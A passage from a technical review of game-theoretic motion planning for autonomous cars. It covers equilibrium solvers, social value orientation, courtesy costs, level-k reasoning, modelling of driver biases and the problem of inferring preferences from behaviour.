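*Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) uses neither a grid nor a leader. Its method starts with a guess at everyone's strategy and simulates the resulting trajectory. It then approximates the motion as linear and everyone's costs as quadratic around that trajectory, because a computer can quickly find an exact solution to such games. It moves all the strategies a small step towards that solution and repeats the process until they stop changing. The result is still a feedback strategy, which specifies how each player should adjust when others deviate.

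On a laptop, the method solved a simulated intersection with two cars and a pedestrian in under 0.25 seconds. That problem has 14 variables, so a grid with 30 points per variable would have almost 5 × 10²⁰ states. The method's computation per iteration grows with the cube of the number of players and the cube of the number of variables, so doubling the number of cars multiplies it by about 64. On a grid, going from two cars to four would square the number of states, which is already 656 billion for two cars.

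In another test, with pedestrians instead of drivers, a small wheeled robot crossed a room where two people were walking. It replanned every quarter of a second, taking under 50 milliseconds each time. When one person unexpectedly turned sharply right, the robot changed its path to keep its distance. This shows that the method is fast enough to correct its predictions, but a single demonstration is little evidence of how often they are right.

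The search is fast but local, and it may not converge. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also simulated three people swapping places in a narrow hallway, starting the search from 500 random guesses. The starting guess in effect determined which equilibrium the search reached. Almost all the runs ended in one of three patterns, which differed in who made room for whom. Five runs ended differently, with people passing within half a metre of each other although the objective was meant to keep them a metre apart.

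The choice of equilibrium may not matter for a traffic simulator. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) accepts whichever local equilibrium its starting guess leads to, since any of them resolves the conflict between the simulated drivers. But a car on a real road needs to use the equilibrium that the other driver is following.

*Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that infers which equilibrium the people around it are playing. The robot solves the game from many starting guesses, updates the probability of each equilibrium it finds as people move, and plays its part in the most probable one. In simulation, this predicted people's paths more accurately and led to better outcomes for everyone. In the merge example, a car using this method would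 wait if the other driver's movements suggested that he expected to go first. The method assumes that the humans have already agreed on an equilibrium, through cues too subtle for a robot to read.

In *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025) instead let the engineer choose the equilibrium by specifying a global objective that ranks the options. This makes the car's choice explicit, but it resolves the conflict only if the other driver would choose the same equilibrium.

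### More cars, but fixed plans again

Many newer solvers are faster partly because they look for an open-loop equilibrium, in which every player commits to a full sequence of actions at the start, instead of a feedback equilibrium. Rowold, Langmann and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames*, point out that the two kinds of solution generally differ when there are several players, even if nothing unexpected happens. In their racing simulations, the two could lead to fundamentally different behaviour.

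In the two-step merge, one open-loop equilibrium has the car hold its speed and then merge, while the driver leaves the gap open and then brakes. If the car is committed to merging, the driver only loses by closing the gap. These plans are not a feedback equilibrium, because the car would wait if the driver closed the gap. An open-loop solver can therefore return a plan that relies on a threat the car would not carry out.

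*PDO-Split* (Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) uses open-loop strategies and relies on replanning for feedback. Its solver separates the equations into a part in which the drivers' interests agree and a part in which they conflict. It does the time-consuming calculation for the first part once, reuses it, and treats the conflict as a correction. This provably works when the paper's measure of conflict is below 1. The measure averaged 4 × 10⁻⁸ in a simulated six-car merge and 2 × 10⁻⁴ in a race. The merge was so close to cooperative because all the drivers wanted to avoid collisions and keep up their speed, and got only a small reward for staying ahead. The measure would presumably be higher if a driver were determined to keep the car out.

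Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery*, write that controlling more than four vehicles in such games had remained elusive. Their solver is over four times as fast as earlier solvers of its type. Many solvers stop at a point where small changes barely affect anyone's reward, but a driver may still be able to do better, in which case the point is not an equilibrium. Their solver includes a correction that makes this less common. Even so, as the number of merging cars rose from two to eight, the solver found a solution less often, and fewer of its solutions were true equilibria. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) also checks whether each solution is a true equilibrium.

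| Planner | Players | Computing time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues, 2018 | Two simulated cars | Not reported; long game solved in advance |
| Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019 | Two simulated cars and a pedestrian | Under 250 ms from scratch |
| *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, 2026 | Four miniature race cars | Typically under 130 ms |
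| Zhang and Tsiotras, 2026 | Six miniature race cars | 120 ms on average |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Eight miniature race cars | Under 200 ms |

The tasks and computers differ, so the times are only a rough guide. Other planners save time in different ways. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*, spread the solver's iterations over successive moments of driving instead of completing them all at each moment. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) limits two vehicles to 160 candidate strategies each and finds an equilibrium in under 50 milliseconds.

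A planner can also keep feedback but simplify it. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria with Sparse Inter-Agent Dependencies* (2024) computes strategies in which each player reacts to only some of the others. When players saw each other's positions imprecisely, these strategies lowered the values of the players' cost functions by up to 77% compared with the standard equilibrium, because they reacted to less of the noise.

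In the experiments with miniature cars, one planner computed trajectories for the whole group, and each car followed the trajectory it was given. No car had to infer which equilibrium another driver expected, or share the track with a person who wasn't following an equilibrium.

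## Estimating how much a driver cares about others

The planners described so far assume that another driver lets a car in only when that is best for himself. Real drivers often slow down for a stranger without being forced to. The assistance game assumes the opposite extreme, a fully shared reward. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) uses one number to place each driver between these extremes, and the car estimates that number as it drives.

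### An angle between selfish and altruistic

The number is the driver's social value orientation (SVO), a measure from psychology of how much weight a person gives to others' outcomes relative to their own. Schwarting and colleagues write it as an angle φ:

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

A driver at 0° is egoistic and counts only his own reward. At 45° he is prosocial and counts both drivers' rewards equally, and at 90° he is altruistic and counts only the other's. A competitive driver, at −45°, gains from the other's loss. If two drivers are both at 45°, they maximise the same sum, so they share a reward, as in the assistance game. If both are at 0°, their rewards are separate, as in the 2016 planners.

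Suppose a driver loses 2 points by letting another driver in, and the other driver gains 5. The first driver yields if 5 sin(φ) is greater than 2 cos(φ), which requires φ to be above about 22° (tan(φ) > 0.4). Yielding is worth −1.1 points to a driver at 10°, so he holds his speed. It is worth 2.1 points to a driver at 45°, so he yields. If the other driver stood to gain 20 points instead of 5, anyone above about 6° would yield.

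Psychologists usually measure the angle by asking people to divide money. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) presents a questionnaire of this kind. In one item, the participant keeps between 50 and 100 units, and a stranger gets 150 minus that amount. Across this and two older questionnaires, about 59% of participants were prosocial and 35% individualistic. The boundary between these two groups on the new questionnaire is 22.45°, which happens to be close to the threshold in the merge example.

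Even with a driver's questionnaire score, a car could not predict much about a single encounter. When 100 other people filled in the questionnaire and then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, their angles had a correlation of only 0.24 with whether they cooperated, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in their choices. The questionnaire therefore does not show that about 60% of drivers would let the car in.

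### Reading the angle from a driver's motion

Schwarting's car infers the angle from how the driver moves. It predicts the path he would take under each of several candidate angles and assigns higher probability to angles whose predicted paths are closer to his actual one. A second version scores how close to optimal the observed path is under each angle.

In the merge example, suppose the driver's angle is either 0° (egoistic) or 45° (prosocial), with equal probability at first, and that he is noisily rational with β = 1. He opens a gap 12% of the time if egoistic and 89% of the time if prosocial. If the car sees him open one, it raises the probability of 45° from 50% to 88%. But if nobody wants to merge, both types hold their speed, so the car's estimate doesn't change. Schwarting and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°. The estimate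 was poor until the car neared the end of its lane, converged quickly while the two vehicles interacted, and drifted away again after the merge.

The car can mistake a driver's self-interest for concern about others. In the earlier merge example, the driver loses 2 points by braking and 10 in a near miss, so even an egoistic driver brakes once the car has started to move over. If the car underestimates how much he dislikes near misses, it would attribute his braking to a larger angle, and might then expect him to make room even when he has no selfish reason to.

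*SocialDriveGen* (2025), a method for generating simulated traffic, raises two further objections. The angle sets only the ratio between the two weights, so it can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about his own outcome or anyone else's. Drivers also can't usually see where another driver wants to go, so they can consider that driver's safety and comfort but not his goal. In the merge example, the driver can weigh the other car's 5 points only if he realises that its driver wants to merge.

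### Putting the angle into a game

Schwarting and colleagues use the estimated angles in a game in which every driver maximises his own weighted utility. They look for a Nash equilibrium between all the drivers rather than making the car the leader, because in many traffic situations it is unclear who should lead.

Letting the drivers adjust to each other in turn until nobody changes can find an equilibrium, but this can take too many rounds. The researchers therefore write down the mathematical conditions for each driver's actions to be optimal and solve them together as one optimisation, with the safety constraints included. The car updates the angles every time it replans. The solver finds only a local equilibrium, in which each driver has a full sequence of actions, so the problem of choosing between equilibria and the weaknesses of fixed plans remain.

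Schwarting and colleagues tested the car's own driving only in simulations. In one, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic. It predicted that two egoistic drivers would not yield, waited for them, and turned when an altruistic driver slowed down and opened a gap. In the other, the car merged after estimating the other driver's angle. The researchers gave the simulated drivers their angles, so these tests show that the method works when its model of people is right.

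### Where the 25% comes from

Schwarting and colleagues compared four methods of predicting vehicles' positions in 92 merges from an on-ramp. The merges came from NGSIM, a public collection of vehicle paths recorded on American highways. Each method's error is its mean squared error relative to that of the first method.

| How the method treats the drivers | Error |
|---|---|
| Each plans alone and treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
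| They play the game, and all are egoistic | 0.947 |
| They play the game, each with the best fixed angle for that encounter | 0.821 |
| They play the game, with angles updated as they drive | 0.753 |

The reported 25% fall in squared error is relative to the obstacle method. The fall is about 20% relative to the game with egoistic drivers, which is the fairer test of the angle itself. The typical distance between predicted and actual position shrank by less, about 13% from the first method to the last, because squaring the errors exaggerates the change. The researchers had also learned the reward functions from NGSIM data, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would transfer to other roads.

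The updated angle predicts better than a fixed one because it changes within a single merge. In the paper's example, the driver in the target lane looks egoistic after two seconds and leaves too small a gap. Three seconds later he drops back and looks more prosocial, and once the other car is in, he closes the gap and looks egoistic again. In psychology the angle is a fairly stable trait. When Murphy's participants took the questionnaire twice, a week apart, their scores had a correlation of 0.92. An angle that changes within seconds describes the driver's current behavior more than his character. *SocialTraj* (2025), which feeds the angle into a neural network that predicts vehicle paths, assumes only that it stays consistent over a limited time.

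The angle may partly reflect the situation. Merging drivers in NGSIM looked more competitive than the others (p < 0.002), perhaps because their lane was about to end. The automated car's behavior may also matter, since drivers in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* reacted differently to a car that yielded than to one that did not. The same driver might therefore seem more selfish around a pushy car than around a patient one.

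### Charging the car for inconvenience

The car also needs a weight of its own. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that selfish objectives did little harm while cars merely kept out of people's way. Once planners could predict how people would react, cars with the same objectives began to cut in. The researchers kept the leader-follower model of 2016 and added a courtesy term to what the car minimises:

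total cost = own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the alternative)

The car measures the inconvenience it causes against an alternative in which the driver is better off. If merging gains the car 5 points and takes away 2 that the driver would otherwise have kept, the car merges when λ, the weight it gives the driver's loss, is below 2.5. Here λ plays the same role as the tangent of the car's own angle, so the limit corresponds to about 68°.

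Sun and colleagues tried three alternatives:

- the car is not on the road at all;
- the car does whatever is best for the driver;
- the car carries on as it was.

The choice of alternative matters when a driver wants to turn right into the path of a car that is going straight. Suppose he loses 2 points by waiting, the car loses 3 by slowing down for him, and λ is 2. If the alternative is a world without the car, the car loses 4 points by making him wait, so it slows down. If the alternative is a world in which the car carries on, he would have had to wait anyway, so the courtesy term is zero and the car goes first. In the simulation, the car yielded under the first two alternatives and went first under the third.

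The car's current plan does not affect the driver's cost in the alternative, so subtracting that cost changes every plan's score by the same amount. The subtraction can change the car's choice only through the cutoff at zero, which gives the car no credit for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative. Under the second alternative, nothing the car does can leave him better off, so the cutoff never applies and the term works exactly like a plain weight on his cost. Sun and colleagues argue that penalizing the car for all of the driver's costs, instead of only the increase, might make it too cautious, but without the cutoff both penalties would lead to the same choices. They justify the cutoff by the finding that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

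With a larger λ, the simulated car left a bigger gap when it merged ahead of the human driver, and it merged behind him if he was going faster. At an intersection, it waited for him before turning left. In another scenario, an obstacle blocked the car's lane, so the car had to use the oncoming human driver's lane to get past. When there was another vehicle behind it and λ was high enough, the car backed up to block that vehicle until the human had passed. It did this because λ weighted only inconvenience to the human, not to the vehicle behind. The researchers concede that this may not be practical on a real road, and that it is difficult to be courteous to many people at once.

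They also looked for courtesy in recorded human driving. From 100 lane changes in the NGSIM dataset, they learned one cost function with the courtesy term and one without, and used each to plan 53 other lane changes. The plans made with the courtesy term were closer to what the drivers had done and left more room for the driver behind. This is evidence that drivers consider the people behind them, although a driver who leaves room because he fears being hit from behind would behave in much the same way.

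Later papers changed the definition of inconvenience. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) rewards the car for leaving the other driver's behaviour as it would have been without the car. If he would have braked 5% of the time and now brakes 60%, the courtesy reward falls from 1 to about 0.5. This penalises any change, including one he would welcome. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) considers a car with a human driver behind it, and measures his inconvenience as the squared difference between his speed and the speed limit. This is easy to measure, but it counts a driver who likes to go slowly as inconvenienced.

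### Planning as though both drivers were on one team

Another planner gives the two drivers a joint reward. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, consider two cars that start side by side and must swap lanes before the road ends. The automated car searches for the pair of plans that maximises

α × own reward + (1 − α) × driver's reward

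As in the perfect-collaborator model, the car predicts that the driver will follow his half of the joint plan. The car knows which lane the driver wants, and the researchers assumed that his reward has the same form as the car's rather than learning it from data.

The study recruited 21 people, kept the 19 with a driving licence, and recorded 325 drives on a short and a long road. The participants saw the road from above, steered with a keyboard, and did not know that the other car was automated. The table gives the share of drives in which each car failed to reach its lane.

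| Selfishness α | Human failed | Car failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

People also merged sooner with the car at 0.6 than with the fully selfish one (p < 0.05). The differences between the middle settings are small. With about 54 drives per setting, the car's advantage at 0.6 over full selfishness is two or three drives.

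Participants rated the completely unselfish car the least considerate. Its objective contained only the driver's reward, so once he had changed lanes, the car's own choice of lane no longer affected its objective, and it steered back and forth at random. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people call a driver considerate only if he seems to be acting rationally. A completely unselfish car, which has an angle of 90°, has no plans of its own that others could predict.

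The study can't separate the effect of selfishness from that of bad prediction, because α controls both. A car with α = 1 ignores the driver's goal and also predicts that he will pursue the car's goal instead of his own. Bansal and colleagues attribute the selfish car's results to this false prediction. They present α = 1 as equivalent to the leader-follower planner in this task, but that planner predicts that the driver will pursue his own interest. A selfish car that predicted people well might have merged faster than any they tested.

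### Giving way to selfish drivers

A car could also adjust how much weight it gives to another driver's interests to suit that driver. In *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Le and Malikopoulos, 2022), the car sets its angle to 90° minus its estimate of the driver's, so it is generous to an egoistic driver and assertive with an altruistic one.

In the merge example, if both sides use Schwarting's utility, the car following this rule merges in front of exactly those drivers who are willing to let it in. The driver yields if his angle is above 22°, and the car merges if its own angle is below 68°. Because the two angles add up to 90°, each condition holds exactly when the other does.

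Le and Malikopoulos use slightly different objectives. Each vehicle minimises a cost of its own, *l*₁ or *l*₂, which depends only on its own driving, and a shared cost *l*₁₂, with the angle setting the balance:

car: *l*₁ cos φ₁ + *l*₁₂ sin φ₁

driver: *l*₂ cos φ₂ + *l*₁₂ sin φ₂

They prove that the car can find a Nash equilibrium by minimising a single function:

*l*₁ cos φ₁ sin φ₂ + *l*₂ sin φ₁ cos φ₂ + *l*₁₂ sin φ₁ sin φ₂

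The proof starts by fixing the driver's actions, which makes the middle term constant. The other two terms are the car's objective multiplied by sin φ₂, which is positive, so the car's actions that minimise the function are also its best response to the driver's. The same argument works for the driver. The car can therefore solve one ordinary optimisation problem instead of a game. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium but not that the driver has the same one in mind, and it requires both sides to share the same *l*₁₂.

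In their merging example, *l*₁₂ is a penalty for coming close to a collision. An "altruistic" driver therefore puts a high weight on avoiding a crash, and an "egoistic" driver is closer to the reckless driver that *SocialDriveGen* is meant to distinguish. Giving way to such a driver makes sense for safety, however much he cares about others. In two simulated merges, the car slowed down for an egoistic driver and went ahead of an altruistic one who had stopped for it.

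*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) appears to support the idea that the angles should add up to 90°. In its experiment, 96 people played a keyboard game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle both try to cross first. In the smoothest of the 3,456 encounters, the two players' angles quickly came to total about 90°, while in collisions the total stayed below that.

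However, Yang and colleagues calculate the angles from speeds. A player's reward rises with his average and current speed, and the reward he gives the other rises with the other's average speed. If each speed keeps its own scaling, the average speeds cancel out when we add the angles. The total is then 90° whenever one player's current speed is as far above the overall average as the other's is below it. The finding therefore mostly means that a crossing goes well when one side hurries and the other holds back, regardless of what either thinks of the other.

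Their experiment also shows that if two automated cars both follow the rule, any pair of angles that adds up to 90° satisfies it, and nothing decides which car goes first. Yang and colleagues gave a language model three principles, which were to make the outcome predictable, take complementary roles, and respect whoever has the better position or speed. They then trained small, fast programs to imitate the model. When one of these programs played against a copy of itself, it did much better if it had the third principle, which settles which of two identical players should go first. With all three principles, a program and a human partner together scored 43% more than two humans did.

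### Who sets the car's weight on strangers

No method in this section specifies how much weight the car should give to the interests of people it does not serve. Sun and colleagues call this weight difficult to set.

The passenger is the obvious candidate to set the car's angle. Schwarting and colleagues mention that it could be a user setting, and Bansal and colleagues imagine a rider who normally likes a considerate car but wants a less considerate one when she is late. This fits the assistance game, in which concern for strangers is one more passenger preference for the car to learn. But a less considerate car leaves strangers worse off, and they have no say in the setting. A car at 0° will merge to gain its passenger half a point even if the driver behind loses 2 points, while a car at 45° will not.

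Leaving the choice to passengers could also make all of them worse off. In the example where a driver who lets a car in loses 2 points and the other driver gains 5, someone who yields once and is let in once gains 3 points overall. Someone who never yields but is let in once gains 5, so each passenger does best with a selfish car among considerate ones. But if everyone chooses a selfish car, nobody is let in and nobody gains anything. Schwarting and colleagues describe driving as a series of such social dilemmas.

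A manufacturer could set λ by copying human drivers. Sun and colleagues show how to learn λ from them, but doubt that a car should use the learned value and suggest a higher one, especially when the car is empty. Schwarting and colleagues want the car to behave as other drivers expect, which they say includes being more competitive in merges, but they also say that a prosocial car may be desirable. These aims can conflict, because human drivers find it harder to predict a car that is much kinder than they are. The manufacturer also has a reason to favour its passengers over other drivers, because the passengers are its customers.

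A regulator could end the dilemma by requiring every car to give others the same minimum weight. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) comes close to this idea in a model of congestion. An angle sets how cars approaching a bottleneck weigh their own delay against the cost that one more vehicle adds for everyone. Economists use that added cost to set congestion tolls.

Requiring the same weight in every car can still produce different behavior. Suppose one manufacturer scores the driver's braking as a loss of 2 points and another as a loss of 1. The first car merges if its angle is below 68° and the second if it is below 79°, so if both are required to use 70°, the first waits and the second cuts in. A regulator would probably find it easier to limit something measurable, such as how hard a merging car may make the driver behind it brake. That would protect the driver from the worst merges,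 but it would not determine when a small delay for him is worth a large gain for the car's passenger.

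## Drivers who misjudge risk, look away or reason only so far

To infer a driver's preferences from his actions, a car needs a model of how those preferences lead to actions. Most of the planners described so far use the noisily rational formula, which treats mistakes as random. But people also repeat certain mistakes, such as giving a rare outcome too much weight, thinking only a step or two ahead, or failing to notice another vehicle. If the car's model leaves out these repeated mistakes, the car can misread them as preferences.

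### Stopping at a yellow light

Suppose a self-driving car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic when the light turns yellow. The car can turn if the oncoming driver stops, but turning could cause a collision if he accelerates to make the light. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people recruited online what they would do in the oncoming driver's place.

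Participants imagined that they were returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost them a $500 ticket, but stopping would make them late, and they would have to pay a fine for that too. They chose between accelerating and stopping under different conditions:

- the chance that the light would turn red was 5% or 95%;
- the question gave no figure for this chance, stated it as a percentage, or described what had happened to earlier cars (for example, the light turned red for 19 of 380);
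- they had eight seconds to answer or as long as they liked.

Most participants chose to stop in every condition. This was the better choice at 95%, but at 5% accelerating had the higher expected reward. Participants picked the better option in 93% of trials in which the expected rewards were far apart, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their choices.

The noisily rational model can't reproduce the answers at 5%. It never makes a worse action more probable than a better one, so it predicts that at most half of drivers will stop, whatever the value of β.

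Kwon and colleagues compared it with cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice under risk by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. The model can count losses more heavily than gains, and it replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. At γ = 0.61, a 5% chance counts as about 13%, and a 95% chance as about 79%.

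Suppose the fine for being late is $40. Accelerating has an expected cost of $25, which is $15 less than stopping. A noisily rational driver with β = 0.1 per dollar stops 18% of the time. If he treats the 5% chance as 13%, accelerating seems to cost about $66, and he stops 93% of the time.

Overweighting small probabilities can also make people take more risk. In a follow-up with 17 people playing maze games, 12 chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points, although the gamble was worth 1.25 points on average. To someone who weights the 5% chance as 13%, the gamble would seem to be worth about 3.3 points.

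Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the traffic-light answers and measured how far each model's split between stopping and accelerating was from the participants' actual split. The logarithm of this error averaged −5.7 for the risk-aware model and −3.3 for the noisily rational one (lower is better). The whole advantage came from the 5% condition, and at 95% the two models did about equally well (p = 0.67).

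The risk-aware model fits the answers better, which is partly to be expected because it has more parameters. The researchers describe no separate test data for the traffic-light study. But in the maze follow-up, they fitted each player's parameters on one maze and tested them on another, and the risk-aware model still did better (p < 0.05).

The participants were also answering a survey, not driving. The paper's introduction describes the danger of a driver who takes too much risk and runs the light, but the participants were too cautious. A car that expected them to accelerate would have waited unnecessarily, which isn't dangerous. Kwon and colleagues checked the dangerous case only with simulated answers.

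Some evidence comes from actual driving. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2019) fitted prospect theory to recorded encounters between two vehicles. The model predicted drivers better than a rule based on time to collision, and about as well as a neural network that needed much more training data. *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025) used a simulator to estimate each driver's sensitivity to risk and reports that this helped predict emergency manoeuvres. But according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), prospect-theory models are still hard to calibrate from driving data and cover only single decisions, whereas a merge involves a series of them.

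### How far ahead a driver reasons

A driver may judge the odds correctly and still be wrong about what another driver will do. In the feedback game of Fisac and colleagues, a driver reasons through the whole interaction. In a level-k model, he stops after k steps. A level-0 driver treats other vehicles as stationary objects and does what is best for himself at that moment. A level-1 driver assumes everyone else is at level 0 and acts accordingly, a level-2 driver assumes everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

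In the merge example, where the car gains from merging only if the driver brakes, and he brakes only to avoid a near miss, each level leads to these choices:

| Level | Driver beside the gap | Merging car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Holds his speed | Merges |
| 1 | Brakes | Waits |
| 2 | Holds his speed | Merges |

If the driver and the car are both at level 1, the driver brakes while the car waits for him, and neither goes. If both are at level 2, he holds his speed while the car merges, and they have a near miss. Their choices fit together when one reasons exactly one step further than the other. Then either the driver brakes and the car merges, or he holds his speed and the car waits. The car therefore needs to estimate the driver's level.

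Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, infer the level and the reward weights together. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how a driver at each level would act with these weights, allowing for noise.
2. Compare this with the recorded driving to update the probability of each level for each driver.
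3. Adjust the weights to make the recorded actions more probable, averaging over the levels.

They applied it to forced merges from INTERACTION, a public dataset of recorded traffic. They trained it on 30 encounters and then tried to reproduce 15 others. Two rival methods fixed the drivers' reasoning in advance. The first assumed that every driver reasoned at level 1, and the second assumed that each driver knew the other driver's path and responded to it.

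| Assumption about reasoning | Average distance from the real paths | Correct decisions to yield or not |
|---|---|---|
| Level inferred for each driver | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone at level 1 | 17.38 | 73% |
| Each responds to the other's known path | 24.02 | 60% |

The level-1 method failed in the way the merge example suggests. In one encounter that Tian and colleagues examine closely, it had both drivers yield at first, and the merging driver moved only when his lane was about to end. There were only 15 test encounters, so the gap between 93% and 73% is about three encounters, and the ranking could change with more data.

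Assumptions about how the drivers reasoned also changed what they seemed to want. When the researchers inferred the drivers' reasoning levels, the merging driver balanced progress, comfort and safety, while the driver with the right of way cared mostly about progress and comfort. When the researchers put everyone at level 1, both drivers seemed to care mainly about safety and comfort. Tian and colleagues find the first result more plausible because drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to others. But nobody knows the drivers' true weights, so the data can't confirm this directly.

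The method assumes that a driver's level of reasoning stays the same throughout an encounter, but the researchers noticed in the recordings that drivers may briefly compete at the start to be the one who reasons further. The method also uses a coarse grid of positions and speeds, and the researchers tested it only with pairs of vehicles.

### What a driver failed to notice

Sadigh's probing car treated a distracted driver as someone who cares less about collisions. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) instead model a driver who cares about collisions but plans without considering some of the objects around him.

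In their model, a driver picks a set of objects C to pay attention to, and makes the best plan he can as if nothing else were there:

P(C) is proportional to exp(value of the resulting plan − number of objects in C + bias towards C)

The value is what the plan is actually worth on the full road. Subtracting the number of objects accounts for the effort of keeping track of them. The bias covers habits, such as a driver from a warm region paying little attention to ice.

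Suppose that noticing a merging car would improve a driver's plan by 3 points, minus 1 point for the effort of noticing it. Without any bias, he notices the car 88% of the time. With a bias of −3 against looking at merging cars, he notices it only 27% of the time. If a driver with this bias holds his speed, he probably hasn't seen the car, however much he dislikes near misses.

To infer the bias, the algorithm considers every set of objects the driver might have noticed. It multiplies the probability of each set by the probability of his path given that set, and adds up the results. It then picks the bias that makes the observed driving most probable.

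Banerjee and colleagues first tested this on a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice on which a car could slip sideways. They simulated 1,000 drivers and recovered their biases about ice and cones well, but biases about parked cars less well, because hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that drivers noticed them anyway. In the example above, if noticing the merging car were worth 20 points, a bias of −3 would have almost no effect on behaviour, so the algorithm couldn't detect it.

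The model is less useful for the most dangerous lapses because it assumes that drivers already attend to the objects that matter most, as though they knew the consequences of overlooking each one. A driver reading a text message may miss the most important vehicle on the road.

The researchers also ran ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the paths of a driver who overlooked ice. They gave the algorithm the true reward for everything except ice and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. The policy from the best-fitting reward still didn't match the driver's behavior. It mainly used one of the two icy patches he crossed, and sometimes didn't reach the goal.

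For a larger test, they chose ten busy scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. They simulated 215 drivers with different biases, each of whom noticed only one other vehicle at a time, and the algorithm reliably recovered the biases. Although the scenes were real, the drivers were computer programs built on the same model of attention, and the algorithm knew their reward. Banerjee and colleagues call testing on human behaviour an important next step.

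The algorithm also needed about 12 minutes of driving data from each person. A car could collect that much from its own driver before handing over control or giving advice, but not from another driver who is beside it for a few seconds.

### Why one action fits several explanations

All three models have to separate what a driver wants from how he pursues it, but his behaviour shows only the combined result. Researchers call this an identification problem.

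When the fine is $40 and the chance of red is 5%, a driver might stop at the yellow light because he judges the odds correctly but dreads the ticket as though it cost $1,000, so accelerating seems to cost him $50. He might also stop because he counts the ticket at $500 but treats 5% as 13%, so accelerating seems to cost about $66.

The two explanations predict different behavior when the fine is $300 and the chance of red is 50%. The driver who dreads tickets compares $500 with $300 and stops. The driver who misjudges the odds treats 50% as 42%, so accelerating seems to cost about $210, and he accelerates. A car that had attributed his earlier stops to dread would expect him to stop again and might turn left in front of him.

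More data can separate these two explanations, but it can't solve the problem in general. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable account of how the person plans. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

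Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a driver's behavior doesn't reveal what he wants. A driver who wants to avoid crashes and always succeeds behaves exactly like one who wants to crash and gets every decision backwards, and the second description is hardly longer than the first. An even simpler explanation is that a driver wants to do whatever he does. To rule out these explanations, engineers have to assume things they can't derive from observation, such as that drivers generally don't want to crash.

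The theorem allows every way of planning, including absurd ones. Engineers who consider only a few biases have already made many of the assumptions the theorem shows are necessary, and data can then count against some combinations of bias and preference. In the grid test, for example, none of the bonuses for ice that Banerjee and colleagues tried could explain the behavior of the driver who had overlooked the ice.

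The car only has to predict a stranger's behaviour, so two explanations of it are equally useful if they make the same predictions in every situation he will face. But the car acts on its passenger's reward, so it matters why she stops at yellow lights when she drives. If she really dreads tickets, the car should stop too, but if she only misjudges the odds of getting one, she might be better served by a car that drives through. The car could predict her driving perfectly and still not know which to do.

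### When a known bias helps

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people with various biases to measure how much a wrong model of bias matters. When a robot assumed that these people were noisily rational, its belief about their rewards could end up less accurate than before it observed them. The robot often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

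A biased person could reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational one, as long as the robot knew the bias. Random mistakes are the simplest example. A perfectly rational driver always brakes if braking is better, whether by 1 point or by 3. A noisily rational driver with β = 1 brakes 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so after enough encounters the car can tell how strongly he prefers braking.

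Chan and colleagues found the same effect with short-sighted planning. In their driving simulation, a driver wants to merge between two slower cars while keeping up his speed, and the robot has to work out which of four weights he puts on speed. When he plans seven steps ahead, he merges between the cars whatever weight he puts on speed. When he plans only three or five steps ahead and cares a lot about speed, he leaves the road to overtake the car in front.

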